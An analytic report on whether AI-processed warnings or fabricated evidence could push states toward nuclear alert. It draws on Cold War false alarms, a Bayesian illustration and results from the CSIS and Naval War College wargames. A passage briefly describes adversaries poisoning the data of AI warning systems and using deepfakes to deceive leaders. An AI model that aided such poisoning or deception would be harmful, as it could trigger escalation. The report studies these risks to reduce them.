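# Wargames on AI early warning, fabricated evidence and nuclear alert

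## How a false warning could lead to a nuclear alert

Nuclear early warning uses satellites, radars and analysis to detect a missile attack or preparations for one. False alarms began soon after the first systems were introduced. In October 1960, a US warning radar in Greenland registered its own signals, reflected off the moon, as incoming missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

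In recent years researchers and governments have asked whether warning information processed by artificial intelligence, or fabricated evidence, could push a state towards a nuclear alert. A nuclear alert is a raised state of readiness of nuclear forces, short of using them. Fabricated evidence means images, video, audio, documents or news that someone has made or altered to show something that did not happen. Nobody can test these effects on real forces in a real crisis, so much of the work consists of tabletop exercises and wargames, in which people play officials facing an invented emergency.

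### From the sensor to the leader

After a run of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater described how the American warning chain works in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The chain begins with satellites that look for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, which the system compares with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. A less sensitive detector would ignore more of them but might also miss a real missile, and the senators called this balance a continuing problem.

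Ground radars check the satellite's warning. A radar tracks the missile as a solid object, not by its heat, so a reflection that triggers a satellite warning should not appear on radar. Engineers call this use of two physical effects dual phenomenology, and Hart and Goldwater treated it as the critical cross-check on doubtful data. The basic order has not changed since. UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work* (2026) lists infrared satellites first, radars second and processing centres third.

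Then people have to decide what the readings mean. In 1980 four command posts shared this job: NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and that centre's alternate. When a reading looked odd, their duty officers joined a "missile display conference". If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only a "missile attack conference" included the president. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences, and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. There were four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

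Two of those four cases show how unclear the evidence can be. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, described the first in a White House memorandum, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). One of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the reading to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In the second case, the missiles were real. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands, where one missile's possible track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

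Detection, checking, briefing and the president's decision all have to fit into a missile's flight time. Hart and Goldwater put that time at about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile, but a missile from a submarine near the coast can take much less. The National Security Archive gives 25 to 30 minutes of warning for the satellites that the United States deployed from about 1970, about 15 for the older northern radars, and three to seven for the system that watched for submarine launches. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official who later ran the CIA, put the time to order retaliation at three to seven minutes in a memoir that the Archive quotes.

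That figure describes the worst case. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gives a wider range in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He writes of "mere minutes" under launch-on-warning, a policy of firing before the incoming missiles land, but of days or weeks in other crises. A slow crisis leaves more time to check a report, but also more time for false reports to accumulate.

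Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. The US system contains more than 200 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). It is meant to ensure that the weapons always work on the president's order and never without it.

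### Alert and launch

An alert and a launch are separate acts that different people can order, as the false alarm of 3 June 1980 showed. At about 2:26 a.m. the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines, and later the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. A faulty chip had caused the alarm by replacing some of the zeros in a routine message with 2s. According to Hart and Goldwater, the alarm never reached the conference that includes the president. Officers well below him had raised the readiness of nuclear bombers on their own authority, as their instructions required.

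Commanders accept weak evidence at this stage because a parked bomber is easy to destroy and its crew can always switch the engines off again, whereas a ballistic missile cannot be recalled. But an alert is also dangerous, because the other side may detect it with its own satellites and radars and mistake it for preparation for an attack. The National Security Archive reports that journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might react to signs of an American alert and set off a "chain reaction". An unnamed official would not rule it out. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter that the false alarm of November 1979 was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

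SAC changed its procedure after June 1980. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, in most conditions, he first had to compare the data he received directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD. This inexpensive change added a check between the warning and the alert.

### Where AI enters the chain

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American warning systems as "semi-automated", meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the results. Whether any of this counts as AI is not fully settled.

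At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2025, 30 nuclear and AI specialists broadly agreed that AI was already present in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The meeting's report describes this as "classic AI", meaning software that follows programmed rules, such as software that merges data from several command centres. According to the report, the United States is probably exploring machine learning as well, but any use of generative AI, which produces text and images, is unclear. Three months after the report came out, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems.

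This disagreement is partly about what counts as AI. If rule-based software counts, then the computers of 1980 nearly qualify. A background paper in the Federation's own report uses a narrower meaning, systems that learn from data, but it also states that the US military has used "narrow AI tools for years" on signals intelligence and early warning. Neither document names a particular system. Shanahan's claim about intentions is hard to reconcile with Senate testimony that he quotes from March 2025, in which the head of US Strategic Command said his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". A cautious reading is that rule-based software routinely merges warning data, and that there is little public evidence of machine learning inside the warning chain.

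Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other proposals would have AI match the infrared signature of a suspected launch against known missiles, or spot unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would merge video, satellite images, radar and classified reports into "confidence-scored alerts", according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The request allows the software to work with human analysts, under human supervision only, or automatically.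 It covers space and missile threats in general, and the unit was still looking for a supplier.

AI can also affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. Militaries increasingly use AI decision support. This software uses machine learning to merge, interpret or summarise information, or to suggest options, for a human who decides. Shanahan regards such indirect influence as almost certain and worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they read. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, makes the same point about intelligence analysis and targeting. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports, from contracts and commanders' statements, that AI is also entering the systems that try to predict launches. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's error nearly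 caused a confrontation when US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship, according to a CNN report that nuclear-news reposted as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

The main argument for using AI in early warning is that it could save time. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that faster and fuller analysis could give leaders longer to think and de-escalate. Some participants in the Federation's workshop shared this hope, but others expected quick analysis to encourage quick decisions and speed up the conflict. Which of them is right depends on more than the software. Even if a machine saves two minutes, the people and procedures between it and the president may use them up.

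The workshop also placed rule-based early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, while Messmer treats a false positive in early warning as a central danger. The two views are compatible only if the output goes to an operator who has time to check it.

Existing political promises do not cover the use of AI in early warning. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a state can keep that promise while a machine supplies most of the information behind the decision.

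### Two routes to a false warning

AI could contribute to a false warning by misreading true data. A false warning could also arise if people and machines correctly processed false data. The best-known false alarms of the Cold War include precedents for both.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The satellite data were genuine, but the system had mistaken unusual sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, doubted the warning. Messmer recounts that Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and knew that the system was new and little tested. He did not report an attack, and nobody can say what his superiors would have done if he had. They later reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

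On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, described the episode to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The screens showed over 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but working satellites and radars detected none. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon began to notice anomalies within a minute, and a threat assessment conference rejected the warning in under six minutes. Fighters and the president's airborne command post still took off, though the president was not aboard.

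Accounts of the 1979 false alarm still differ on its cause and, more seriously, on how US forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the alarm to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open human error, computer error or both. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, states that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown assured the president that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any US nuclear force. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews manned their aircraft, which some writers might call an alert and others might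 not. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had the best access to the facts, but he also had a reason to sound reassuring.

Modern AI adds risk to both routes. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, needs a great deal of data, and there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from. Messmer expects that a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misinterpret the signals in a nuclear one. It is also hard to find out why a neural network reached its answer, so an officer in Petrov's position would have less information for judging a warning. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. The Federation's report notes that people follow machine instructions even when they can see reasons not to.

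The scenario on NORAD's screens in 1979 appeared by accident, but an adversary could feed false data into a warning system deliberately. One method is data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data on which an AI system is trained or runs. Another is to bypass the sensors and deceive the leader directly. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, in *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, summarises a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Erin Dumbacher on deepfakes, which are convincing synthetic or altered recordings. She cites a fake video from 2022 in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and a fake from 2023 in which President Putin seemed to announce full mobilisation. She argues that a better fake might persuade a nuclear-armed leader that an enemy was about to strike first.

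A second kind of sensor, such as radar, protects well against a misreading like the one in 1983, because radar does not pick up sunlight on clouds. It protects much less against a forged video, which can cause harm before any alarm sounds.

### How much one alarm proves

A small calculation brings these points together. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside the warning services knows the real ones and some of them may be unknowable. Suppose that the chance of an attack, before any alarm, is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in every 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that an alarm means an attack:

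(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

Even if a detector catches 99% of attacks, a warning from it may have only about a 9% chance of being real, because attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack is under way on 1,000 of 10 million occasions. The detector catches 990 of those attacks, but it also gives false alarms on 9,999 of the 9,999,000 occasions when there is no attack. False alarms outnumber true ones by about ten to one.

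| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One alarm | 990 | 9,999 | about 9% |
| Two alarms, fully independent | 980 | 10 | about 99% |
| Two alarms, the second repeating the first's error half the time | 980 | 5,000 | about 16% |
| One alarm, after fabricated news has raised the believed prior to 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 9,900 | about 91% (believed) |

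The second row shows the effect of dual phenomenology. If a radar with its own independent 1-in-1,000 error rate also reports missiles, that eliminates nearly all the false cases and raises the chance of attack to about 99%. In the third row, the two alarms are not independent, perhaps because two programs learned from the same data or two screens draw on the same computer. If the second source repeats the first's mistake half the time, about 5,000 false cases remain and the chance of attack is only about 16%. The second and third rows look identical to the officer in the room, who sees two attack alarms in both.

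In June 1980, faulty equipment at NORAD caused errors on the displays at both SAC and the Pentagon. Officers recognised the problem partly because a chip was producing random numbers, which made the two displays disagree. Software that summarises other software's output could spread a mistake far more consistently. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a scenario in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose a response. The commander then has three documents that agree because they all derive from the same fictional strike.

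Fabricated news can raise a leader's estimate of the chance of attack before any alarm sounds. In the last row of the table, the detector is as good as before, but forged reports have raised that estimate to 1 in 100. After a single alarm, the leader would put the chance at about 91%, when it is really still about 9% because the news was false. A forger could therefore cause an alert without tampering with a satellite or radar, by making people expect an attack and then waiting for one of the system's usual false alarms.

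The two American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came without an acute crisis, and operators' expectations seem to have affected how they judged the warnings. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, operators were sceptical of the November 1979 warning from the start because tension between the superpowers was low. The National Security Archive describes relations at the time as already difficult, so tension may have been higher than the Union suggests. The Archive also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that in a period of serious tension officials might have been jumpier and launched the bombers, or worse.

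The same arithmetic supports the case for better software. If machine learning cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 without missing more real attacks, there would be a tenth as many false alarms, and a single alarm would be correct about half the time. But each remaining false alarm would be more persuasive, and operators would have had less practice in rejecting them.

A confidence score can obscure all of this. In October 1979, a radar mistakenly reported a missile off Oregon with high confidence. An official with only a few minutes could easily mistake a score that measures how closely a signal resembles a missile for the chance that an attack has begun.

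### The kinds of exercise

Organisers use exercises to investigate whether officials actually make these mistakes. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants play officials and respond to a scripted crisis, usually without rules that decide outcomes. As the crisis unfolds, the organisers hand out pieces of information called injects, such as a sensor report, a news clip, an alarm from an AI system, or a video that later turns out to be forged.

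In a wargame, the players' decisions affect what happens next, or the organisers record them as the result. In an experimental wargame, the organisers run the game many times and randomly assign groups to different versions of the scenario so that they can compare the groups' choices. For instance, some groups might learn that an AI system produced the warning, while others receive the same warning from human analysts. If the groups with the AI warning go on alert more often, and there are enough groups to rule out luck, the source of the warning is the likely reason.

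In some studies, researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which make the decisions in a simulated crisis. These model-played simulations provide evidence about the models, and only indirectly about the officials who might one day consult them.

Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no current simulation can capture all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in a real crisis. They can't measure how often a warning system fails, but they can record what people do when it fails, including whether they check that a second report is independent of the first and whether they raise the alert before they finish checking.

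## The CSIS exercises on surveillance technology in a nuclear crisis

In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, ran eight tabletop exercises about the stage of a nuclear crisis before any alarm. Players had to decide how far the United States should go to find out what a nuclear-armed opponent was doing. The exercises were part of a two-year study with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which CSIS published as *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020).

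The study is about "strategic situational awareness", which means knowing what is happening around one's forces, detecting threats and telling real attacks from false alarms, and which includes early warning. In the *Introduction*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues explain that strategists long saw almost no risk in better awareness. Cold War satellites and radars watched from far away and detected an attack only after it had begun, so they gave their owner little help in striking first. A drone over a missile base, however, could show an attacker where to aim, and the country that owns the base may treat the drone as the start of an attack.

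### Players and scenarios

Nearly 150 people took part, including policy experts with senior government experience, young researchers and military operators. According to CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways*, they met at Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the National Defense University, the Kings Bay submarine base and CSIS. Five sessions used a scenario about China and three used one about North Korea. CSIS labelled only the last session, which used the North Korea scenario, as one for senior experts.

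The China scenario, "Blind Spot", takes place in 2024. After Chinese and Taiwanese warships pass dangerously close to each other, China demands that Taiwan's navy leave the Taiwan Strait. It also brings forward a yearly live-fire exercise and extends the zone in which it requires aircraft to identify themselves. Twelve hours before play begins, US ships near Taiwan report large errors in satellite navigation, and several US satellites that photograph the region stop returning images. China has been blinding satellites and broadcasting false GPS signals. The president's guidance to players is to protect US forces and interests, limit China's influence and reassure allies while avoiding escalation.

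"Risky Business" is set in 2025, after fighting has started. North Korea attacks a South Korean island after a shipping dispute, takes 50 marines hostage and demands economic relief and political concessions. When it doesn't get them, its troops cross the border and occupy a ridge 20 kilometres inside South Korea. American reinforcements are 30 days away. The US president wants the North Koreans out without a large conventional war and without giving them cause to use nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction.

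In both scenarios, the players had to work out how to get a better view of the situation and whether trying to would make it worse. Neither scenario opens with a report of incoming missiles.

### How the teams made their choices

Each session had two teams. The technology team played the intelligence and defence staff who run sensors and other means of collection. It drew up a "collection plan" from a menu of emerging technologies, listing options that each paired a technology with something to observe. In some sessions this team met online beforehand to save time.

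The policy team played the Deputies Committee, the group of officials just below cabinet rank who prepare national security decisions for the president. It discussed each option with the technology team and then voted on it alone. It could also attach conditions, which CSIS called guardrails, such as keeping a drone out of Chinese airspace. CSIS recorded the votes and collected examples of the guardrails:

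| Technology | China: approved / offered | North Korea: approved / offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small satellites | 6 / 8 | 6 / 6 |
| Uncrewed aircraft | 15 / 25 | 16 / 25 |
| Crewed stealth aircraft | 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 |
| Underwater drones | 9 / 15 | 1 / 3 |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | 3 / 6 | 1 / 3 |
| Network intrusion through an unknown flaw | 4 / 7 | 3 / 3 |
| AI analysis software | 5 / 6 | 3 / 3 |
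| Small sensors placed near a target | 1 / 4 | 2 / 2 |
| All options (sum of the rows) | 45 / 76 | 33 / 48 |

The smaller numbers are rough, because CSIS's text and table don't always match. CSIS writes that policy teams never approved crewed aircraft in the North Korea sessions, but its table shows one approval. The text reports four votes on nets of underwater drones in those sessions, but the table shows only three votes on underwater drones of every kind. The approval rates also depend on which options the technology teams chose to put forward, so they don't rank all the available options.

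### What the policy teams accepted and refused

Policy teams approved 78 of the 124 options (63%), more than the study's discussion of caution might suggest. But many approvals came with tight limits. Every approval of an uncrewed aircraft restricted where it could fly.

Borders mattered most to players, who were reluctant to enter a country's recognised territory, waters or airspace, even in the North Korea scenario, where the crisis was severe and the United States was much stronger. They worried less about areas that the opponent merely claimed, such as China's extended air zone. In those areas, they often preferred equipment the opponent could see, because it would send a message as well as gather information. Few players favoured stealth. They accepted that it might help an aircraft survive but doubted that it would keep the flight secret, and they feared the effect of a surprise discovery.

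They also treated the air as more dangerous than the sea. If China shot down an aircraft, pictures could spread on social media and force the president to respond, whereas Washington could deny or ignore the loss of an underwater drone. Policy teams in the China sessions approved fixed nets of underwater drones at narrow sea passages all four times, but approved the more capable autonomous models, which would have gathered more useful information, only a third of the time.

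A real event affected at least one session. In June 2019, midway through the series, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. A group that played the China scenario afterwards decided that the United States should send crewed, non-stealthy aircraft into the contested area before any drones, because it thought a drone would be too easy a target for China. CSIS suspects recency bias, which means giving too much weight to recent events. That is plausible, though the incident was also good evidence that states do shoot down drones.

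The players disagreed about cyber espionage. Some thought it routine ("states do cyber intrusions all the time and it doesn't start wars"), while others feared that China would read an intrusion into its command networks as the start of an attack. Nobody found a good way to separate nuclear from conventional command systems, even just to monitor them. The groups therefore tended to reject cyber espionage, although they badly needed to know what the other side's leaders were deciding.

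Policy teams were bolder with North Korea. They approved cyber espionage every time, and some players also wanted to plant malicious code. The teams also put fewer limits on surveillance of North Korea's NC3 systems. One participant called it "deeply irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about the country's nuclear forces. The votes on these options were far from unanimous.

This is the closest the exercises came to the question of nuclear alert. Hersman and colleagues argue that if North Korea believed the United States could find and destroy its mobile missiles, it might see any American surveillance flight as a threat to them and fire them before it lost them. No team played North Korea or China, so the exercises could not test that argument.

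CSIS attributes the greater boldness to the weaker opponent and the more advanced crisis. The overall approval rate was higher, at 69% compared with 59% in the China scenario. But the two scenarios differed in both respects, and not all the same people played both, so the votes can't show which difference mattered.

### Engineers and officials

The technology teams repeatedly found the policy teams' decisions "irrational" or too conservative. They considered how well a device would work and what it would reveal, and most expected it to work as designed, but they gave little thought to how the opponent would interpret its arrival.

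For the policy teams that was often the main subject. Even when they approved small satellites, they wanted a diplomatic message to go with the launch. They assumed equipment was more likely to fail, and they kept asking what they would learn from a risky option that they could not learn from a safer one. The technology teams often had no clear answer. CSIS partly blames an age gap and a lower "technology IQ" among the policy players, but their question was reasonable, and a real Deputies Committee would probably ask it too.

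Policy teams were at first sceptical of pseudosatellites, uncrewed aircraft that fly very high and stay over one area for days or weeks. After talking with the technology teams, they approved them in five of six votes. So at least some of the resistance came from unfamiliarity, which officials can overcome before a crisis but hardly during one.

### Caution as a source of risk

The organisers knew from the start that intrusive surveillance could provoke an opponent, but they had not fully anticipated that the players' anxiety about escalation might complicate the crisis and make escalation more likely.

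*The Way Ahead*, the concluding chapter of the CSIS study, describes how this could happen. If leaders refuse a source of information because it looks provocative, they know less, so an enemy move may surprise them or they may misjudge what the enemy intends. Hersman and colleagues warn that leaders may have to "fly blind" and then either escalate by mistake or accept very bad terms.

Because attacks are rare, a single alarm proves little until a second, independent source confirms it. Leaders who turn down the second source have to act on the first alone. Most of the tools in the CSIS exercises would have monitored ships, troops and missile sites rather than launches in progress, but a report that an enemy is fuelling its missiles needs an independent check just as much.

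The exercises show that players often refused or restricted collection. The organisers inferred that these refusals would have made war more likely, but the exercises did not test this, because nobody played the opponent and so neither refusing nor approving a flight had any consequences.

The Global Hawk incident also supports caution. In *Pathways to Escalation*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues write that after the shoot-down the United States reportedly planned strikes on Iranian military sites, which the president called off at the last minute. The loss of one drone nearly led to an attack on a country without nuclear weapons. A policy team that kept drones out of Chinese airspace may have accepted knowing less to avoid something worse, and the exercises don't show which risk was larger.

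CSIS designed the sessions to inform discussion, not to produce repeatable measurements, a limit they share with most tabletop exercises. It warned that players relied on borders to judge what would provoke an opponent, which may reflect Western assumptions that China or North Korea does not share.

### How much of the technology was AI

Very little of the technology in the CSIS exercises involved AI. *Risk Factors of Situational Awareness Technology and Strategic Stability*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, lists the 28 technologies that the organisers presented. One is AI analysis software, and another, "cognitive electronic warfare", uses AI to improve electronic attack and defence. Some of the drones would also have needed AI to steer themselves. Most of the others are sensors, vehicles, satellites and ways into computer networks, though the list also includes plants modified to react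 to chemicals or radiation. AI analysis accounted for nine of the 124 options that came to a vote, or about 7%.

Policy teams approved the AI software eight times out of nine, the highest rate for any technology in the table. Nine votes are too few to support a strong conclusion, but the result seems at odds with CSIS's remark that these players generally mistrusted new and unfamiliar tools. A likely explanation is that the software runs at home on data that other systems have already gathered, so it doesn't cross a border and the opponent can't shoot it down. If players judged each option mainly by how the other side would react, AI would look like one of the safest.

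The AI analysis software poses a different risk because it may be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Analysis Applications* (Frierson and Arias, 2019), a background paper for the project, describes a program under test that greatly overestimated the number of certain weapons batteries in North Korea because burial sites there look much like them from above. The policy teams had some sense of this danger, since their guardrails included testing the software before a crisis and making sure that its operators had high confidence in it. But a team that approves the software and keeps drones away from the site has no new picture to check the software's interpretation against.

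Players voted on whether to switch the software on, so the results also don't show what they would have done with an AI warning of an attack, or whether automation bias would have led them to accept a false one. The results don't cover responses to fabricated evidence either. Hersman and colleagues discuss deepfakes and data poisoning as reasons officials might distrust new technology, but they draw on other people's research for this, not on the games. "Blind Spot" included false navigation signals, but the ships' crews had already recognised the errors when play began.

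### What later exercises added

The dates in both scenarios have now passed, and CSIS has stopped updating the project's website, according to a notice on CSIS's *A study on Situational Awareness and Strategic Stability*. The meaning of "AI" has also changed. Frierson and Arias had in mind software that merges data from many sensors, flags objects in drone video or looks for patterns that might predict an attack. They mention simple news summaries, but not a chatbot that could draft an official's whole briefing.

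The American military has since examined a more severe loss of satellites. In March 2026, US Space Command brought together American and allied governments and contractors for a wargame about a nuclear explosion intended to destroy satellites, as Defense One reported in *A Russian space nuke was focus of US wargame, Space Command says* (2026). The more relevant successor on AI is a set of CSIS simulations from 2023 in which the rival state also had AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes from them that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to change players' estimates of the risk of escalation, but will change how they choose a response.

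## The International Crisis Wargame and doubts about nuclear command systems

The CSIS players voted on how to watch an opponent but were not asked whether to raise the readiness of nuclear forces. From 2018 to 2020, researchers from the US Naval War College and Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran a larger series of games, the International Crisis Wargame, with 580 players, at ten places and once online. Each group filled in a form that included "nuclear alert" as one of the options.

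*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used these forms to study how leaders might behave if hackers could reach nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It distinguished vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let intruders into one's own network, from exploits, which use such flaws against an enemy. Existing theories disagreed about how either would affect a crisis. Leaders who feared for their own NC3 might strike before they lost the ability to, or they might become more cautious. The danger might also come from leaders who were too sure that their cyber weapon would work.

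The game involved no AI, but it is relevant to AI early warning because it recorded nuclear alert as an outcome and some players had reason to distrust their own nuclear systems.

### The crisis and the response plan

Our State and Other State are neighbouring countries with equal military strength, and both can deliver nuclear weapons by land, sea and air. They dispute the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people share Other State's ethnicity. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising there, sends in security forces and declares the region its own. It announces that it will protect its territory by any means, "including the nuclear option".

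The second scenario is much more severe. Other State invades Our State and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using nuclear weapons first.

Each group of four to six people played the cabinet of Our State. They divided the roles of head of state, ministers of defence and state, advisers on the economy and intelligence and, in groups of six, a national security adviser. After discussing the crisis, they wrote a joint response plan in which they described their strategy, ticked any of 16 listed actions, from diplomacy to nuclear attack, and ranked their objectives. Each player then completed a survey about the reasons for the group's choices. The two scenarios took about three hours in total.

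Nobody played Other State, and the groups' decisions had no consequences. Every group that went on to the second scenario faced the same situation, whatever it had decided in the first. This made the groups easy to compare, but it also let players choose an alert by ticking a box, without the risk that a real alert might alarm the other side. Schneider and colleagues answer part of this concern by noting that many plans contained "if-then" steps and that some groups held their exploit back for later, so players were evidently thinking beyond a single move.

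About 71% of the players were American, 73% were men and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16% called themselves nuclear experts. The sessions in Norway and Argentina drew mostly naval officers, the one in Bangkok drew Indian and Pakistani experts, and the online players ranged from students to a former head of state. Players seem to have paid attention, since 97.5% of those online correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73% of people who read the same material in a survey.

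### The four versions

The organisers randomly assigned each group to one of four versions of the game. Every group received two sheets of extra intelligence, one about the enemy's NC3 and one about its own.

A group with the exploit read that it had a new way into Other State's NC3 with "a high probability of success". The attack would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, and Other State might eventually trace it. A group with the vulnerability read that, according to intelligence reports, Other State had the same kind of access to Our State's NC3, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. On the remaining sheets, groups read that they had no such access, or no such weakness.

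The organisers deliberately chose these extreme conditions. Earlier research had found that cyber operations seldom change how states behave, so they wanted a weapon so powerful that a lack of effect would be convincing. Schneider and colleagues concede that one cyber attack could hardly disable a country's whole nuclear force unless its NC3 was very centralised and had few backups. Any effect they found therefore comes from a worst case.

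The first scenario had 115 groups, of which 30 had both the exploit and the vulnerability, 28 had neither, 27 had only the exploit and 30 had only the vulnerability. The article's online supplement, *Appendix A*, prints totals of 30, 29, 27 and 29 in the same order, but its rows add up to the numbers given here, which also match the article's charts. The second scenario had 97 groups, mainly because the groups at three early sessions played only the first.

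### Alert, nuclear use and cyber attack

In the first scenario most groups relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves. A third of them put nuclear forces on alert, and none chose a nuclear attack. In the second, 85% ordered air attacks, 81% went on alert and 9% used nuclear weapons. The table shows how the versions differed:

| Version | Groups (first / second scenario) | Alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario | Cyber attack on enemy NC3 (first / second scenario) |
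| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 / 26 | 38% | 11% | about half the exploit-only rate / 92% |
| Exploit only | 27 / 24 | 41% | 21% | 45% / 82% |
| Vulnerability only | 30 / 23 | 28% | 0% | not stated / just over 30%* |
| Neither | 28 / 24 | 28% | 0% | not stated / just over 30%* |

*One figure for both versions without an exploit.

Schneider and colleagues describe in words only part of the breakdown of alert decisions in the second scenario. Almost 90% of the groups with an exploit went on alert, and the groups with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

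In the second scenario, nearly a third of the groups without an exploit still planned to attack Other State's NC3 (last column), although their briefing mentioned no weapon that could do it. Many of them made the attack central to their plan.

The CSIS players had been much warier of entering Chinese command networks, even just to watch them. In the International Crisis Wargame, many players justified attacking nuclear command as the "less escalatory option", since the attack was covert and destroyed nothing visible. The stage of the crisis may explain much of this contrast, because most CSIS groups were trying to prevent a war over Taiwan, while in the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame the enemy had already invaded. Even so, 45% of exploit-only groups attacked Other State's NC3 in the first scenario, when diplomacy was still their main hope.

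### How firm the differences are

Schneider and colleagues report percentages without significance tests or margins of error, so it is unclear how much of the result could be due to chance.

The total number of alerts in the first scenario is probably 38 out of 115, or 33%, as in the article. One table in the supplement, which sorts the groups by gender make-up, has rows that add up to 39, or 34%, although its printed total is 38. The tables by location and by average age both add up to 38, as do the whole numbers closest to the percentages for the four versions (11, 11, 8 and 8). The difference hardly matters because, with this many groups, the 95% interval (the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 25% to 42% for 38 alerts and from 26% to 43% for 39. No group used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, but a true rate of up to about 3% is also consistent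 with that result.

The difference between the versions is less certain. In the first scenario, 22 of the 57 groups with an exploit went on alert (39%), compared with 16 of the 58 without one (28%). The gap is 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +28. If the exploit had no effect, a gap this large would still occur about one time in five. It would take many more groups to tell whether an effect of that size is real.

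In the supplement, groups that included a nuclear expert went on alert in 23 of 60 cases and the other groups in 15 of 55, also a difference of 11 percentage points. Schneider and colleagues leave the role of expertise to future research, and the evidence about the exploit's effect on alert in this scenario is no stronger than the evidence about expertise.

Location also complicates the comparison. Seven of the 12 groups in Argentina went on alert, an unusually high share, and eight of the 12 happened to hold an exploit. Even if the exploit had no effect and each location had its own alert rate, the uneven spread of versions across locations would have produced a gap of about three points.

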